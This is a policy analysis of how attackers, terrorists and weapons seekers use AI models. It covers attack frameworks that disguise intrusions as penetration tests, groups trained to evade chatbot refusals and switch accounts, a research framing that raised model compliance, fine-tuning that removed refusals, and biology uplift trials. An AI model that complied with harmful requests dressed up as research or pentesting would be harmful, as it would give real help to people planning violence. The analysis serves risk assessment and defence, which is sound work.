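The NCSC also expected organized groups to package AI tools and sell them to novices. Novices did get a packaged tool, but it came from a security engineer who offered a free edition alongside a paid one. The methods are still mostly familiar, as the NCSC expected. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, published on December 5, 2026, describes attackers who rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. Human intruders have always done this, but more slowly, so fewer organizations were harmed.

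The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so it depends less than most assessments on what security companies choose to publish.

### Who switches and who is deterred

The cost comparison led to a prediction that restrictions on frontier services would mainly deter people without much money, skill or determination, while organized groups and states would switch to open models when they needed to. The attacks of 2026 support the prediction about organized groups and states better than the prediction about who would be deterred.

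Google researchers told reporters at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that criminal and state-aligned groups were turning to open-weight models to get around the guardrails on frontier ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. John Hultquist of Google suggested that attackers also wanted to avoid working where somebody might be watching them. Both motives make sense, and the FBI independently listed weak guardrails among the attractions of DeepSeek. But the article doesn't give the number of groups or an example of one that switched.

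None of the cases in the table tracks a single group from a refusal or ban at a frontier provider to its next model, which would be stronger evidence. The only links between the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 and Vapor Panda in 2026 are their nationality and their type of work, so they don't show one group switching models. Vapor Panda also used a commercial model alongside DeepSeek. If that was a restricted frontier model, DeepSeek may have been too weak for parts of the job, but the commercial model may equally have been a second Chinese model on a cheap monthly plan.

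ARTEX may have removed the obstacle for low-skill opportunists. The FBI states that the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Google had made a similar claim in September about attackers with few resources.

The framework's cost and design support the FBI's view. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for the planning in about 60 intrusions as long as the one at Vapor Panda's victim, while the same amount would not cover one with Opus. The framework also does much of what forum members had failed to do with a chatbot, such as choosing the next step and correcting commands that do not work. It routinely presents the task as penetration testing, so the user does not have to supply the wording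 that DeepSeek's models respond to. The agents also label their traffic and accounts with words such as "pentest".

The documented attacks are weaker support. The FBI's notice does not identify any ARTEX attacker as a beginner. One of its main examples is the work of a state-backed group, and the skill of the South Korean attackers is unknown. Many operators left their control panels exposed, often with the default password, but this is poor evidence that they were unskilled. Vapor Panda had been spying for at least five years, and its controller also exposed its own files from time to time.

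"Nation-state-level reach" also refers to how many targets an attacker can attempt. A beginner who points ARTEX at 200 companies may get into several vulnerable ones, but then has to find something there to sell or hold to ransom. This is enough for much ordinary crime, and the opportunistic campaigns that Wiz describes look much like it. Vapor Panda's operators, by contrast, knew which ministries mattered, brought stolen keys from earlier operations and had a use for the mail they read.

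Restrictions on frontier models therefore seem to deter this kind of crime much less since the summer of 2026, even among people with little skill. Before then, a novice who was refused had to use a slow, weak model and direct it step by step. The restrictions probably still matter most for tasks that the newest closed models can do but an open model in the same framework can't. They hinder capable attackers on those tasks too, so it is no longer clear that they hinder the least capable most.

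### What incident reports miss

Every figure in these investigations depends on who could see the attack. Anthropic can read how a spy used Claude, but has no record of the same spy's work on a private copy of GLM. Reports from providers therefore make closed models look more common among attackers than they are. Anthropic's risk percentages describe only the misusers it caught, so the dangerous share would also rise if Anthropic became better at detecting dangerous activity, or if people with simpler needs moved to other models.

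Investigators who depend on attackers' mistakes see a different set of attackers. CrowdStrike recovered Vapor Panda's conversations with its agents because the group's controller exposed them. The victims' records would have shown commands, internet addresses and perhaps the word "pentest", but rarely the name of a model. The evidence on ARTEX therefore comes disproportionately from people who used a noisy tool and did not secure it. Careful, patient attackers who modify the framework, run a private model and work slowly are much less likely to appear in that evidence. They are also the most likely to self-host, so the incidents probably understate self-hosting more than any other route.

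The growth figures need similar caution. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over, and Wiz reported three times as many requests for help from organizations under attack. The NCSC and the FBI also describe a large increase, so attacks almost certainly increased. The size of the increase is less certain because, once companies had published ARTEX's distinctive traces, defenders could recognize attacks they would previously have attributed to a human or an ordinary script.

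Most of these companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced findings on AI-driven attacks together with a product for stopping them, and Wiz's article explains how its software detects each technique. These companies therefore have a reason to emphasize speed and scale, and to prefer the figure of 140 compromised organizations to the figure of nine. They have much less reason to misreport which model an attacker used, since their products work the same way whichever model the attacker uses.

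The hardest gap to fill is how many people gave up before attacking anyone. A person who receives a refusal from Claude, fails to install an open model and loses interest leaves no victim and no incident report. The people behind the 126 attacks that CrowdStrike counted in October could be nearly everyone who wanted to try, or one in a hundred. Restrictions would have achieved almost nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second, but the incident count would be the same. The closest thing to a record of the people who gave up is the set of complaints that Hughes and colleagues gathered from forum members, but they stopped collecting in July, around the time ARTEX appeared.

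## Terrorists and lone attackers

Terrorists and some lone attackers want to kill people, whereas most of the hackers described so far wanted money or secrets. Even a few such attackers could therefore raise the risk of catastrophic harm. They range from untrained individuals with a few hundred dollars to organizations with as much money and skill as a major criminal group. Any of them can ask an ordinary chatbot for help and, if it refuses, look for an open model without safeguards.

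### How models answer terrorists' questions

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first test of AI models built specifically around terrorist misuse. The organization, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, gave 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed) nearly 2,500 prompts and graded the answers. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. The testers stated a harmful purpose in some prompts, gave no purpose in others, and claimed to be researchers in the rest.

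The team tested whether an answer gave more help than a web search would. Software ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and the team graded the difference. For the most dangerous weapons, accuracy also matters, because a confident wrong answer does not help an attacker.

About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond the search results. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the content. Presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, with the same technical content. Fifteen models went beyond public information in at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of them gave accurate, detailed instructions, including some for explosives.

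Two of the open models were altered copies that other people made and shared on ordinary download sites. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, each percentage is based on about 90 answers. These two copies do not explain the overall result, which DW, the German broadcaster, reports as 32 percent usable answers. Even if all their compliant answers were usable, the other 25 models would still have given usable help about 27 percent of the time.

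Unaltered open models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered copies and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Falcon3's good result holds only until somebody removes its safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic can remove Claude's.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a minimum because it tested only single questions in English, covering 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had listed. A real user would rephrase and try again. The figures measure what models will write, and nobody tested whether an untrained person could act on the answers. The overall share depends on the mix of questions, since models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other weapons categories. The organization funded the pilot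 itself, chose the questions and graded the answers, and it offers to help developers with the problem, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

It has since run a larger test. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so the result indicates how many models gave such an answer at least once, not how often they did.

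Even the best-protected services sometimes fail to block harmful requests. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US federal investigators posing as ordinary customers got four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. An attacker who gets this kind of help from a restricted service does not need an open model.

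### Which tools attackers have used

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI helped with the operation itself. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, meaning that the attackers used AI at some stage. They might have killed as many people without it. The count lags behind events because many cases become public only when prosecutors bring charges. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, identified at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

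The cases below come from three sources. *Incident 1625* in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, covers the alleged Paris plot. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the attacks in Finland and New York. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites the Indian investigators' charges over the Delhi bombing.

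| Case | Tool named | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Planning |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Planning (alleged) |
| Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing, May 2025 | An unnamed chatbot | Research on explosives (alleged) |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Unnamed generative AI | Writing a manifesto and preparing the attack |
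| Bomb thrown onto New York subway tracks, June 2025 | Unnamed AI | Help with making the device, according to the suspect |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | ChatGPT, along with YouTube | Learning to make a device |
| Alleged plot against the Louvre and Jewish Parisians | ChatGPT | Research on explosives; the suspect denies planning an attack |

Every product named in these accounts is a mainstream service, and none of the accounts mentions an altered open model running on the attacker's own computer. Investigators of hacking often miss such models because they see only the victim's network. In terrorism cases, the police usually have the attacker's phone and computer, where a downloaded model would leave large files. The lack of any mention is therefore stronger evidence that attackers did not use these models than it would be in hacking cases, although three of the seven accounts do not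 identify the tool.

It is much harder to tell whether AI made a difference. GNET says AI's specific impact is difficult to determine in the cases it describes. The Delhi suspect was also learning from YouTube, and he was linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the region, which may have had other ways to teach him. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism counts this bombing among the AI-assisted attacks. That fairly describes how the group prepared, but it does not establish that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

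### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organized group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both of the movement's main factions had set up units to ask AI systems questions and pass the answers to commanders. Most ordinary fighters had no access.

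Foreign jihadists linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders of one faction between 2023 and 2025, and the other faction learned from different contacts. The trainers supplied laptops and taught the commanders to get past refusals. If a service blocked an account, the unit moved to another one. If it could not get an answer, it asked the trainers for help.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, so they probably used it as a hosted service.

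Former members believed that AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another said that after an attack in which they sent 200 fighters and lost 60, they had learned that it could make sense to send 20.

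These accounts come from former members, and Juelich did not try to measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or claim that any attack depended on it. Some of the improvement may have come from the foreign trainers, who presumably had expertise beyond chatbots. But the accounts are consistent with the earlier evidence that skilled people get more out of a model. Boko Haram already had bomb makers and commanders who could try out a model's answers and judge the results.

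The group also relied on its organization to deal with refusals. A lone attacker has no trainer to call and nobody to manage spare accounts, so refusals should hinder them more. Still, several of the lone attackers in the table seem to have got something useful from a mainstream chatbot.

### The sceptical case

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, start from earlier researchers' lists of the qualities that make a technology attractive to terrorists, which include being cheap, easy to get, simple, reliable, hard to detect and useful for several purposes. Terrorists are often inventive with ordinary objects but seldom work at the frontier of knowledge. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a pocket timer sold to remind motorists about parking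 meters.

CSIS argues that terrorists are cautious about new weapons because a new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and may expose the people who built it. Guns and several familiar types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that can already kill with them has little reason to experiment. Untrained attackers also often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which a chatbot cannot fix.

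Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they find little evidence for the more frightening uses. They recall that Western leaders warned in the 2000s that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would launch devastating cyberattacks. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

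Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about Islamic State, take a similar but less dismissive view. They think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. They add that small efficiency gains can accumulate.

Juelich reported in July 2026, based on interviews, that both Boko Haram factions had been using AI systematically. This weakens one part of the sceptical case made two months earlier by Glazzard and colleagues, who wrote that terrorists had made only limited use of AI and cited another researcher's impression that jihadists did not need it. The sceptics were more accurate about what terrorists would do with AI. Boko Haram used popular chatbots to improve its existing methods of bombing and raiding. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained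 conventional.

### Does an altered open model suit terrorists?

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that an open model without safeguards, running on private hardware, has nearly all the qualities the sceptics list. It is cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt, and no company can watch the user. If terrorists prefer such tools, their conservatism is a reason to worry about open models.

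This is true of small models that run on a gaming graphics card, but not of the strongest ones, since a private copy of Kimi K3 needs at least $160,000 worth of graphics cards. Running even a small model takes more effort than opening ChatGPT on a phone, which may be why the known attackers didn't do it.

A small model may still be enough for an ordinary attack. If small models still trail the best ones by 6 to 12 months, as they did in 2025, a small model today has about the general ability of the leading chatbots of late 2025 or early 2026. It would be at least as capable as whatever the Delhi suspect used. Hadley's argument therefore holds for the shootings and bombings that make up most terrorism. But these attacks require the least help, so an open model adds less danger than how readily it answers would suggest.

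Chemical and biological weapons are different, because a weak model is more likely to make mistakes that its user cannot recognize. If only the largest open models are good enough, the price of hardware keeps lone attackers, but not rich organizations, from running them privately. If somebody offered an altered copy of K3 as a hosted service, however, lone attackers would need only an account. Hadley considers this possible and regards the size of such models as a logistical obstacle rather than a safeguard. A terrorist who used the service would have to trust a stranger with the plan, who might be a police informant.

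Switching to a private model would also remove a chance of catching the attacker. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police when it detects misuse. A restricted service can therefore expose a plot even if it fails to refuse a request, as long as the attacker keeps using it. Stricter refusals might push a group like Boko Haram, which has a dedicated unit and outside technical help, towards models that nobody monitors. They are less likely to make an impulsive lone attacker switch, because he may go ahead with what he already knows.

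### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups have seriously tried to cause mass deaths with unconventional weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, which indiscriminate killing would put at risk. CSIS sees more danger in cults and in people who want society to collapse, because they have no such supporters to lose.

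Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, had the intent and far more resources than most terrorists. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and members trained in chemistry and biology. It also had years to work, because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religion.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, with no known deaths. Genetic tests later showed that its anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people.

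The chemical program did better but fell far short of its aims. The cult built a factory to produce tons of sarin, a nerve agent, but leaks and accidents kept it from ever working properly. Smaller batches killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands more. The sarin used on the subway was impure because members had made it in a hurry, expecting a police raid, and their method of releasing it was crude. CSIS describes the cult's overall achievement as "limited weaponization".

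A capable AI model could have helped with some of this by pointing out mistaken assumptions, including the choice of a harmless strain, and by helping the scientists understand why an attempt had failed. Saving time might have mattered most. The cult worked on these weapons for about five years, and the police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack. If a model had saved a year of trial and error, the cult might have had a much more dangerous weapon by then.

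Members also had to obtain materials without attracting attention, keep a leaking factory running, and work safely with lethal substances, and these problems did not come from a lack of advice. Laboratory work also depends on skills that people learn through practice, and researchers have only recently begun to test how far AI can make up for novices' lack of them. Asahara made matters worse by giving important jobs to loyal followers and demanding quick results. A model might have advised him against both, but this would have helped only if he had followed the advice.

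Refusals from a restricted service would probably not have stopped a group like this from getting AI help. The $160,000 for K3's graphics cards would have been a tiny part of its wealth, and its engineers could have learned to run the model. The restrictions would have mattered only if the cult's scientists needed information that only the newest closed models could provide. A lone attacker with Asahara's aims and $1,000 could still ask a small altered model questions, but would have no laboratory, no colleagues and no way to tell whether its answers were right.

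## Experiments on whether AI helps people cause mass harm

An AI model might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, but history can't show how much. Researchers have tried to measure such help by experiment, mostly in biology, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the first people it infects. Nearly all of the experiments used closed models, so at best they show how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Separate tests are needed to show whether open models are as good.

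### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another without one. Both groups normally have internet access, since the trial measures what the model adds to resources anyone can use. In the strongest trials, researchers assign people to the groups at random, don't tell the graders who had a model, and register the main measure of success in advance so that they can't pick a more favorable one later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies that AI improves performance, which the evidence does not always support.

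Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trials use proxy tasks. In some, volunteers write plans or answer difficult questions. In others, they do harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, say that a good proxy task must be safe for inexperienced people and so hard that few of them could finish it without AI. It should also resemble something a real attacker would need to do. These requirements conflict because making a task safer usually makes it less realistic.

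In a pilot study, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience of laboratory biology, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the internet-only group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Experts had helped anyone who got stuck, the task proved too easy to separate the groups, and ten people are too few to rule out chance.

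### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

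Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory and had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. Three of the tasks together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

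AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a given step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

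So few people completed the three core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and so had outside forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The experts had overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much AI would add.

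The participants with AI could use a frontier model without filters, which restricted services don't offer ordinary customers, but this barely changed how many of them finished. A novice in a laboratory in mid-2025 would therefore probably have lost little by using a weaker open model instead. This may not be true of the much stronger models released since.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make its result too high or too low. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But participants could not study outside their four-hour sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person could spend much longer than eight weeks. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's researchers, who does not know whether such trials overestimate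 or underestimate the real effect.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

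With AI, novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, they scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the novices.

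The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Many novices tried to check the models' answers but didn't know enough to do it well. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

About 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because most of the problems were scientific questions with no stated harmful purpose, so there was little reason for a model to refuse. The result does suggest that a novice can learn a lot of relevant biology from a restricted service without needing an open model.

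Planning an attack is closer to what a terrorist would ask for. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a trial that Amazon ran on an unreleased model, in which 527 people wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The roughly 140 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They imagined a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

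One group planned with the model from the start, and another with only a search engine. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

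The biological plans did not meet this standard. The experts also doubted that the plans written with the model would work, and their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 percent. The standard is strict, so the model may still have helped a little. Gupta and colleagues found a material gain in the radiological plans, however. Amazon responded by training the model further and updating the filter that screens its conversations. A new test then showed no material gain. Neither measure would constrain someone running a private copy of an open model.

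### Why written work and laboratory work give different answers

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A biologist may know from experience whether cells look healthy, or how to handle them without contaminating them. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that lacking this skill is often a bigger barrier for untrained people than lacking knowledge. In an early version of their experiment, AI sometimes conveyed the skill poorly. A model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

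In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique. Over the weeks, people in the AI group lost confidence in the models' usefulness, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Tacit knowledge does not fully explain the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally need a teacher to learn it, yet more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. The models failed more clearly at a task that began with design work on a computer. They often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect genetic sequences, and the novices could not recognize the errors. Participants with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

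Design errors may stop being an obstacle sooner than a lack of manual skill. Better models will make fewer design errors, and many of the 2026 models already do well on tests of similar work. Manual skill still takes practice, though a model that can watch a user's hands on video might shorten that practice. Novices may also get better at using AI. In the 2025 trial, 40 percent of those with AI never sent the models a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. But the heaviest AI users in the trial were no more likely than the others to succeed at growing cells.

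### People with training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because people who already know some biology can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. The laboratory trial does not support this, since AI helped participants with more biology experience no more than it helped the others in growing cells. But all of the participants were close to beginners.

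AI developers have run trials with more experienced people. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates did planning tasks. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. This difference was significant, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

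The larger effect in 2026 is what one would expect from better models, but it does not prove that AI's help to experts has grown, because the two trials used different tasks and grading. Developers also run these trials on their own products and have a commercial reason to find little danger, although Anthropic published a result that makes its model look more dangerous.

Researchers have studied teams the least. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND trial in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some with AI and some with only the internet. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work could be dangerous.

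### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker can also train an open model to be better at the task. In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect by training the model for biology and hacking. It imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data, and could spend at least $1 million on computing. This attacker also had the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

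No opportunist fits this description. The computing alone would cost at least the $1 million that RAND allows an organized criminal group for a whole operation, so the closest match is a leading state-backed group or an unusually rich organization like Aum Shinrikyo. OpenAI also used its own training methods and staff, which few groups of any kind could match. It noted that even assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

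The first stage of training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The second stage trained the model on biology problems with a web browser, using public and private datasets. OpenAI then compared it with o3, one of its best closed models at the time, and with leading open models.

| | Compared with o3 (closed) | Compared with open models of mid-2025 |
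|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Usually the best, mostly by small margins |
| Four outside biology tests | About equal on average | Three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking tests | Equal or worse on all | Not compared |

Much of the improvement in biology came simply from stopping the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Far less capable attackers could also get a model that doesn't refuse, since models already altered this way are free to download. Even after training, the model was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

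OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little to the danger from existing open models. It had not given the other open models the same training, so it may have underestimated what a skilled attacker could already do with them. It also warned that if developers justify each release only by showing that it is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in danger.

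### Open models in 2026

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open model, compares 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on biology tests. The expert scores below come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks and developed the tests. On some tests, experts answered only questions in their own specialty.

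| Test | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology laboratory methods | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, with scores from 48 to 61 percent. On molecular biology, K3 scored ten points higher than the best model did on its own in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, though the two studies may have used different versions of the test. Someone with a leading open model today therefore probably has access to at least as much biological knowledge as the people who used frontier models in the 2025 trials.

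The open models also did well on a computer task that involved planning how to assemble a piece of DNA. Eleven of the 13 solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. The task is related to the design work that mid-2025 models got wrong in the laboratory trial. But a program checked the answers, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

Most of the models did little to prevent misuse, even without alterations. When Reflection AI sent them 398 high-risk biology requests, ten of the 13 refused no more than 36 percent, while Beam refused 65 percent. A user whom Beam refuses can switch to another model or download an altered copy.

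Reflection AI included no closed models in these tests, so the results do not show how far open models trail in biology. The lag in hacking is not a reliable guide to the lag in biology, as UK AISI warned. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at the simulated network attack, but GLM-5.2 beat it by six points on the virology test. In OpenAI's experiment, the same kind of training that improved gpt-oss at biology hardly improved it at hacking. The model had never refused hacking tasks, and the browser was of little use for them.

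Hacking and biology also involve different work. An AI agent can carry out a whole computer intrusion, see immediately whether each command worked, and try again for a few dollars. In biology, a person has to do the physical work, a single attempt can take days, and the cause of a failure may remain unclear. Hacking tests can therefore measure an open model's skill at planning and using software, which also matters in biology, but not its ability to guide a person through an experiment.

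### A trial with open models

Reflection AI also gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used K3, with no other source of information. An expert graded the plans.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but one K3 user scored 56, and the other nine averaged about one point.

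Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The low scores make this plausible for most novices in a five-hour session, but the trial cannot establish it. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how well the same people would have done with a search engine. The sample is also too small to tell whether the person who scored 56 was unusually able, good at using AI or simply lucky. If many people attempted such a plan, the few who got furthest would matter more than the typical score of zero.

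The comparison between the two models is also uncertain. Beam refuses more biology requests than K3, so some of its users may have scored badly because it refused to help them. Someone who removed those refusals might do better. Reflection AI also had an interest in showing that its model added no danger beyond that of K3, which was already public.

### The evidence by actor

| | Written tests and plans | Laboratory work | Open models tested with people? |
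|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gains on test questions, but no material gain in biological attack plans | No significant gain in completing the core tasks; signs of faster progress | Yes, in one trial with 20 people and no group without AI |
| Trained individuals | Gains not significant with GPT-4 in 2024; significant with a frontier model in 2026 | No known trial | No |
| Organized teams | No significant gain with models from 2023 | No known trial | No |

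A novice who switches from a restricted frontier model to an open one probably loses little, because few novices completed the laboratory work in 2025 even with unfiltered frontier models. The future risk is that both kinds of model improve until a novice can succeed, with open models reaching that point some months later.

A trained individual could lose more by switching to an open model if the 2026 trial with biologists accurately measured how much a frontier model helps. Nobody has shown how much of that gain an open model would provide. The knowledge tests suggest that an open model could provide a large part of it, but in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a model's score poorly predicted what people achieved with it. Measuring how much an open model helps trained biologists is the most important missing experiment, since they already have some of the manual skill that novices lack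 and may have access to a laboratory.

An organized team could combine trained people with an open model that it runs privately and perhaps trains further. OpenAI's worst-case test measured only what the model could do after further training, without people using it. The RAND trial used models that are now three years old.

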